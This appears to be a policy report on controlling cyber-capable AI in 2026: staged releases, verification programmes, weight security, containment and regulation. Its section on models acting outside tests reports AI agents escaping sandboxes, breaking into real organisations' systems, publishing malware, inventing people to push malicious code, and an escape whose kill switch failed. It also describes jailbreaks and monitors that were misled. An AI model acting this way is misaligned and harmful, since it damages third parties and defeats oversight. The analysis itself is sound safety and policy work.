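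At most 15 of those 34 reports (44%) can turn out to be real vulnerabilities, compared with 94.2% in Anthropic's figures. The two rates come from different judges. Anthropic's rate is based on assessments by outside security firms and includes valid bugs even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix them. One project cannot show that the general rate is wrong, but maintainers still spend time reading the reports they reject.

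Anthropic's spending did little to relieve this shortage directly. At the launch, it promised 25 times as much in credits for using Claude as it gave in donations. In August it added a $35 million fund, also in credits, to help open-source developers fix flaws, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits let a project use AI to sort reports and draft repairs, but someone still has to check that each repair works and breaks nothing else.

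### Who was left out

Organisations outside the first group spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including companies in power, water and health care, sectors the first group had barely covered. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

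Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others use, which is a sensible way to allocate limited access. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small hospital benefits without using Mythos itself. But the hospital still has to install the update, and Microsoft won't check software the hospital wrote itself or how it set up its network.

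Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The programme still included only two hundred organisations, at most 0.1% of that number.

OpenAI gave more people access from the start than Anthropic did. In April it offered a less restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to users who passed its highest level of verification, while Anthropic was still choosing its partners individually. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes both companies as responding to similar risks. No one has compared how much their users fixed or how much misuse each approach allowed, so it is unclear which struck the better balance.

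### One model, two releases

On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. It made Claude Fable 5 available to everyone and gave Glasswing's partners access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without Fable 5's cyber safeguards.

The difference is that classifiers check users' requests to Fable. If a request concerns hacking or most of biology and chemistry, or appears to be an attempt at distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. A student who asks for help finding flaws in software, for example, gets the older model's reply. Anthropic also began keeping all conversations with these models for 30 days, including those of business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

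Before the launch, outside testers working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable to identify software flaws and, in one case, to provide a working exploit. Their report prompted a government export-control order that took both models offline until 1 July.

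Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that Anthropic then added a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic maintained that the technique had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos. If so, the safeguards had a gap, but the technique did not release the capabilities the company was withholding. When Fable returned, some of Glasswing's partners, including foreign ones, were still waiting for Mythos 5 because the government had first approved a group of American organisations.

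The new classifier also interrupted more harmless programming work. Anthropic had said at the launch that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards, but an average over all users can hide large differences between them. Someone who writes marketing copy may never notice a safeguard that interrupts a security researcher every day. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that several companies' models were refusing defenders' requests at high rates.

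Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between different AI models, said the interruptions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. In September Anthropic announced 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The company called this an improvement in its safeguards, but the drop could mean either that its classifiers had become more accurate or that they were letting more harmful requests through.

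### How trusted access programmes check users

Anthropic replaced much of this case-by-case selection in October 2026, when it opened Mythos models to applicants through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI's equivalent is called Daybreak. Both have levels, with stricter checks for more dangerous work:

| Programme and level | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo identification or business registration, and a description of the work |
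| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Business registration, evidence of professional security testing, and stricter security at the applicant's company |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | A detailed review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | For individuals, an identity check, a paid plan and a physical security key |
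| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | A review of the organisation and its planned work |

The lowest levels of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* cover defensive work such as analysing malware. Red teams, who attack systems with the owner's permission, need the next level because their requests look much like a criminal's. Only the top level covers testing systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are off limits to everyone.

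A testing firm applying for Red Team Access can prove its competence with evidence such as an official accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A company's own team might supply professional certificates or a redacted internal test report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, to a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. Applicants must also state that they carry out background checks and control the devices their staff use.

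Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It sets no target for Specialized Access. A two-week wait matters little to a firm planning next year's tests, but it could take up most of the time in which access would be useful to a company that applies after hearing of a new threat.

Both companies also try to stop outsiders from using approved accounts. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical key whose sign-in credentials cannot be copied. Anthropic's programme requires organisations to replace their software's digital keys at least every seven days, and the higher levels do not allow such keys at all. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, Anthropic found that the attackers had used a single stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have prevented at least two-thirds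 of that use, unless the attackers had stolen another key.

These checks establish who someone is and where they work but reveal much less about their intentions, so an employee with a good record and bad motives could pass. Monitoring has to cover that gap, which is why Anthropic normally requires participants to let it keep their data. The checks can also fail for technical reasons. OpenAI discovered a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to reapply.

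Independent researchers still get less access than companies do. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red. According to OpenAI, this means they can use GPT-6.2 Astra only with its standard safeguards, not with reduced refusals. Anthropic lets individuals use Mythos models for defensive work, but not for offensive testing. People who find flaws in their spare time have contributed a great deal to computer security, but they are the least likely to have an accreditation, or a company or client to vouch for them.

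### When the dangerous thing is a finding

Developers who restrict a model must still decide what to do with the flaws it has already found. Researchers usually keep a flaw secret until a repair is ready. This secrecy is more urgent now that AI can quickly turn a public description of a flaw into a working attack. In one test, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already disclosed Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

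Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that fixes arrived on 21 October 2026. But news of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites.

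Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). The emergency measures may have worked, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit widely than people feared. The leak still forced some website owners to choose between limiting their service and running it with a known weakness.

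A mathematical weakness has to stay secret for much longer than a software bug. In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that keep internet traffic secure. Because these flaws lie in the mathematics behind the methods, programmers cannot remove them by correcting a few lines of code. Organisations have to replace the affected methods with newer ones, known as post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics.

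The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to their findings. They did not name the affected methods, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish how they found the weaknesses. Withholding these details protects people who have not yet switched from the affected methods, but it also prevents outside cryptographers from judging how serious the problem is.

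The official warnings did not settle that question either. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies said in a statement on 2 December that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

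The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (December 2026). The joint statement announced no pause. It argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

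The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, made a similar case that week in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. By her reasoning, a company can keep a dangerous method secret and still look for others. Stopping the search would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that someone else may find.

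The case gives her argument some support. Two competing companies found weaknesses of this kind within a few months of each other, so a third could plausibly do the same. But more research produces more secrets to protect, and each person who learns one could leak it. Her argument is strongest when defenders can act on a warning without knowing the details, as they can here because the replacement methods already exist.

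### How quickly withheld capabilities spread

The AI Security Institute's estimate of four to seven months is the most recent measurement of the diffusion lag in cyber capability. If that lag holds from April 2026, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November.

That date is only a projection. The institute measured the gap from each closed model's release, but competitors could not buy access to Mythos Preview, so they had less to learn from. Anthropic forecast a later date. In June it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Its forecast covered both closed and open-weight models, and any of those companies might release its model without adequate safeguards.

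Distillation is one way to shorten the lag. Anthropic accused Chinese companies of it in February 2026. On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026).

In talks in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. AI companies do commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict.

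Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If they are right, American companies could stop every distillation campaign and still see their lead shrink, because Chinese developers also make their own advances.

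Fable's safeguards may only partly prevent its hacking ability from spreading in this way. Someone who copies Fable's public answers will get few about hacking, because Opus 4.8 handles those requests. But Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at programming and reasoning, which Fable offers to everyone. A competitor that copied Fable's programming skill might get some of its hacking ability too. Anthropic also uses classifiers to detect distillation, but it found one illicit case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models within months of their release.

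Once an open-weight model has a capability, other developers can argue that their release adds little risk, as Reflection did with Beam. One company's release can therefore make several others happen sooner.

### How much time staging can buy

Together, the measured lag and Anthropic's forecast suggest that a developer can keep a cyber capability scarce for about four to twelve months. In the exposure formula, any delay beyond that point adds no protection. The lower end is more realistic if the aim is to keep the capability from people who can download a model. The estimate could soon be out of date because the lag has been shrinking.

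Whether a few months is enough depends on the repair. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws in one version of its browser within weeks, but replacing cryptography takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several years to switch their systems, and an urgent effort has brought the expected finish forward only to the first half of 2027. Both companies have plenty of money and engineers, and they knew about the weaknesses before anyone else. A city government or a maker of medical devices will probably take longer, so the secret would have to last longer than any diffusion lag yet measured for cyber capabilities.

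Keeping a model secret for more months might do little for open-source software without more people to review and fix flaws. By November, maintainers still had to fix or reject over 4,400 reported flaws, and Anthropic had more than 30,000 possible flaws that no outside firm had reviewed. Since attackers will eventually have models that can find the same flaws, paying maintainers to clear the backlog could help more than delaying the next release by a month.

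## Case evidence on contained development inside laboratories

A model can do harm before its developer releases it. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could use the model for private ends, or the model could act on real systems during a test meant to be closed. Contained development aims to prevent all three, and some measures help with more than one. Cutting a training cluster off from the internet makes it harder for a thief to copy the weights and for the model to reach other people's computers, but it does much less to prevent misuse by an employee whose job is to give the model instructions.

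### One laboratory for the whole world

The most centralised form of contained development would allow only one laboratory in the world to build advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed that governments create this laboratory by treaty and share its benefits. Everywhere else, training a model with more than a set amount of computing would be illegal, though companies could still build narrow systems.

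They suggested a limit of 10^24 arithmetic operations per training run. A thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would reach it in under 12 days. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the limit, since they already track the size of their customers' jobs. Member states would check one another's compliance and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

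The laboratory's computers would have no link to the internet. Staff would work in separate groups, pass strict background checks, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison if they leaked secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues find the Manhattan Project encouraging because the US military kept it secret from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But one well-placed insider was enough to breach that secrecy. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos whom British security had cleared, gave Soviet intelligence details of the bomb's design.

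The proposal acknowledges that a single laboratory would probably make slower progress on safety than many groups trying different approaches. A network of fewer than ten sites might do better, but it would be harder to protect. If each site had an independent 2% yearly chance of losing a copy of the weights, the chance that at least one of five sites would lose a copy in a given year would be nearly 10%.

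Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as training became cheaper, which would require the ever-wider monitoring that Toner warned about. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $1 million in four years.

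The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to the ban, and it has become harder to carry out since 2023. The laboratory would have started with models about as capable as GPT-4 and moved on to stronger ones only after making those provably safe. Anyone can now download models more capable than GPT-4, and a ban on new training runs would not recall them. The plan would also put all advanced AI under one management, and any central control carries a danger of abuse.

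Other proposals call for a "CERN for AI", after the laboratory near Geneva where many countries share a particle collider. Ho and colleagues describe one version, an AI Safety Project, that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for safety work. It would not need a ban and might run alongside companies' own efforts.

Ho and colleagues doubt that such a project could get adequate access to companies' models, and they question whether it would be worth drawing safety researchers away from frontier laboratories. The events of 2026 strengthen the second doubt, because most known containment failures happened while companies or their contractors were training and testing models. Researchers who had left for a separate institute could have done little about them.

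### Security levels for model weights

For companies that keep building their own models, the usual yardstick for protecting weights comes from RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security by the kind of attacker each should withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
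| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top state agency, in a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

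Moving up a level is hard because the attackers have much larger budgets. An attacker at level 5 can spend a thousand times as much as one at level 3, and can also recruit or blackmail staff. RAND thought that defending weights against the most capable states would take years of extra investment, as well as help from national security agencies.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave an unusually detailed account of its own defences, describing more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the model's weights. It designed these controls mainly to stop skilled non-state attackers. Its standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, or sophisticated insiders with access to the systems that handle the weights. By that account, Anthropic's protection roughly matched RAND's third security level against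 outside criminals but fell short of it against insiders.

Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave its secure systems, which helps because model weights take up so much space. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief could copy it out in about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need nearly 12 days at a megabyte per second, giving staff far more time to notice. The limit works against employees as well as hackers, unless an employee can change it or carry out a storage device.

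A company's description of its controls does not show how well they would withstand a real attack. Developers also have good reasons to keep the details private, so outsiders can seldom tell which security level a laboratory has reached. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring because a successful spy would try to leave no trace.

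Insiders have taken other AI secrets. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI data centres over about a year, while secretly working for companies in China. The files concerned chips and software rather than a model's weights.

People can also gain access to a restricted model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, weeks after withholding Mythos Preview from the public, Anthropic investigated a report that outsiders were using the model. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* cites Bloomberg's account that a small group from a private online forum had gained access through a system reserved for Anthropic's vendors. The weights apparently weren't stolen, so Anthropic could still cut off this access. But the case suggests that a laboratory's security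 depends partly on its contractors.

### Models that acted outside their tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. The intrusion involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before OpenAI's disclosure, without knowing which model was responsible.

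The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during these runs. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave them access.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then used what it had collected to enter a security company's database. A research model broke into another organisation's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed the activity.

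In August Anthropic found that the first review had missed a set of transcripts, the records of what a model did and wrote during a test. They contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into real systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the four known incidents and no others as serious.

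If the search caught only half of such incidents, it would have had about a 6% chance of finding all four. Finding them all is encouraging, but Anthropic knew about the four when it designed the search, so it may have been better at finding them than at finding something unfamiliar. Models that review other models can also be misled. When Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the whole episode as a simulation.

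In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It changed this explanation after more analysis, concluding that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing their task. In a simulated version of one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply outside a simulation.

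The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

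Nine of the ten runs came from the 43 that used Mythos 5 (about 21%), and the tenth came from the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI had given these agents internet access to download tools, so unlike the OpenAI models, they did not escape from anything. It had also turned off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI acknowledges that it accepted this risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as capabilities grew. The case shows that a public institute can make the same sort of mistake as a company, which matters for plans to move advanced AI into public laboratories.

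Outside contractors increase the risk. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by one partner, the security firm Irregular. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, Irregular also found a case in which OpenAI's models got internet access by mistake and broke into a real website. If several laboratories use the same supplier, an error by that supplier can affect all of them.

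### Tests with the safeguards off

Nobody intended these harms, so they were not malicious use, but they show the conditions a thief or corrupt insider would find inside a laboratory. Developers often run tests with reduced safeguards, sometimes on models the public can't yet use.

The difference could be large. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. In the earlier example of a capable model behind strong safeguards, an insider using the unprotected version would be a hundred times as likely to succeed as a customer, without needing a jailbreak.

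The slow discovery of several incidents suggests that laboratories could also be slow to catch malicious insiders. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident and about three months to find the earliest of the others. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every training or test run in which models could use tools. An employee who hid a harmful job among thousands of legitimate tests might have gone unnoticed for just as long. Anthropic says that Claude never tried to hide what it had done, but a malicious employee probably would.

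Measures designed to catch a misbehaving model may not stop an employee who misuses it. A monitor that looks for signs of deception in a model's reasoning could find nothing wrong when the model faithfully follows a corrupt employee's orders. The laboratory would need separate checks on the employee, such as a second person's approval for any test without safeguards and records that the employee cannot alter.

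### OpenAI's pauses and offline training

Since April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has required safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI judged that Astra might be at that level. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

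OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems more strictly and expand monitoring. It aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alarms, staff would have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false. If they couldn't, they would pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring took about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, a substantial amount for a company that competes on how much it can train.

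Anthropic saw no need for such a pause, arguing that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misaligned behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That confidence is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's acknowledgement, in a later assessment, that its pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment as severe as Mythos 5's. Anthropic did pause outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly halted its own while it strengthened its defences, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*.

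OpenAI's new defences soon failed when, on 20 September, a research model got out of a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. The monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed*, the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Detection met the company's August target, but the response took far longer than the 30 minutes allowed.

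OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. The suspension ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI did not announce the end of the suspension until 23 October, so for three weeks the public could not tell whether it was still in force.

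OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. After the Hugging Face incident, it had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging and identity checks. It then had AI agents attack those connections, and the agents found flaws in nearly all of the services involved, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI fixed the flaws, but it plans to keep training offline until it considers its other safeguards strong enough.

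This is the strictest form of containment that a leading developer has described, and commercial pressure may make it hard to maintain. Hausenloy and colleagues noted in 2023 that connecting AI to the internet makes it more capable and more attractive to customers. A company that trains offline could fall behind a rival that does not.

OpenAI also built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system covers every job in which the company's researchers run a model, and halts the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output stops if the system itself breaks down, so a failure like September's should end the run. A stop order also goes out automatically when monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

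Faster detection would now help more than a faster off switch, because the 35 seconds begin only when someone or something decides to stop the model. If OpenAI's staff had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged September's alarm, the run would have ended about 19 minutes after the trouble began. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its weekend intrusion, roughly six a minute over 48 hours. At that pace, a model could take more than 100 actions in 19 minutes.

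OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which set out the evidence that a system is safe enough, as in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this standard an aspiration. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release, but it conducts both itself.

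### Outside assessors

In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies promised to let independent assessors work inside them. Until then, outsiders had usually tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour and wanted to become an embedded assessor, so it stood to benefit from this argument, but the timing of the incident supports it.

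Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Its October announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, says that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other assessors have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR also agreed to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to confidential information and permission to interview staff.

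OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developer's control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect problems such as deception. The assessors publish their own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

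These terms seem narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts his pledge of "employee level" access with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met the pledge. Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under, so readers should be able to tell how much its conclusions cover.

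GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate serious concerns. A visit of six weeks or four months falls short of that. It can show how a laboratory behaved while the assessors were there, but a company could relax its controls after they left. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that assessments may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. The assessors are there by agreement with the company, and what the law should require is a separate question.

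For malicious use, the larger gap is that the assessors Apollo and Transluce are studying how models behave, not whether an employee could steal the weights or use an unprotected model for a private purpose. GovAI's list of priorities comes closer to covering these risks because it includes the security controls and permissions of AI agents working inside a company. Assessors need vetting too, because each one is another person with inside access.

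Davidson and colleagues recommend audits for hidden loyalties. These audits would need at least this much access, as well as assessors whom a suspected executive could not send away.

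## Laws and policies proposed to prevent misuse

Most of the controls described so far are voluntary, and a company can drop them when a competitor pulls ahead. A law can bind every developer in a country, including those that would rather release first. As of December 2026, the European Union and California have binding rules for developers of frontier models. The US Congress has passed no comparable law, so the federal government relies mainly on export controls and voluntary agreements.

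### Computing power and chips

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Governments can use one before a model exists to be tested, by asking developers how much computation they will use to train it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, marks it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

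A proposal published by the Carnegie Endowment (2023) would have required developers of large models to report each model's size, training and known capabilities to a confidential registry. It would also have made it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model.

Compute thresholds remain in force in the EU, at 10^25 operations, and in California, at 10^26. Officials can apply them easily because few organisations have enough chips to reach them. A hundred thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would reach 10^26 in under 12 days, while a thousand would take more than three years.

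However, a threshold is based on the computation used in training rather than the danger of the resulting model. If the computation required keeps falling at the rate Ho and colleagues cite, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^24 in four years, so developers could build it without reaching either threshold. There is also no direct evidence that reporting reduces misuse. Officials can use the reports to decide which companies to watch, but they still need the power to act on what they learn.

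Export controls on chips apply before a model is trained and can limit how many organisations are able to train frontier models. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the terms several times and allowed some sales. However, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

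The controls have not stopped capable open-weight models from appearing. In the AI Security Institute's measurements, the gap between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks narrowed while the controls were in force, though it might have narrowed faster without them. For misuse, the larger problem is that running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a chip shortage that holds back a national laboratory will hardly affect a fraudster with a downloaded model.

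### Limits on the most dangerous capabilities

A legislature could also restrict particular capabilities, regardless of the computing power behind them. Microsoft's policy paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes legal boundaries on AI that does AI research by itself, with limits that tighten as the AI becomes more autonomous and capable. For other dangerous capabilities, the paper proposes a law that gives the government powers in advance. Officials could begin by demanding information and tests, then impose conditions on deployment. If necessary, they could restrict a developer's computing power or put the capability under stronger public control.

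None of these proposals is law, and Microsoft is less certain about outright bans than about testing. In its summary, Microsoft calls for an "evidence-based conversation" about whether to prohibit the most dangerous capabilities. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, reports one specific proposal to keep AI built to break encryption out of private hands.

A rule against models "built to break encryption" would be hard to write. A general model trained for programming and mathematics might also find weaknesses in cryptography, and that description would not cover it. The rule could instead cover any model able to break encryption, but a developer may discover that ability only after training. By then, the law could control who uses the model and how it is stored, but it would be too late to prevent the model from gaining the ability.

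No country has tried a limit on AI research for long enough to show whether it works. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent. It prohibits countries from developing biological weapons, but the Soviet Union joined and still ran a secret weapons program, Biopreparat. The convention had no inspection system to detect the violation. A limit on AI research inside a company would need inspectors who could see the research.

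### The June 2026 order and the recall of two models

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the order set up a framework for "voluntary" federal oversight and that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Under the framework, companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

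On 12 June, less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026), the department told the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if the person is in the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

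The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day with the new classifier described earlier. Poireault reports that, according to Anthropic, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". The episode therefore led to at least one improvement in safeguards.

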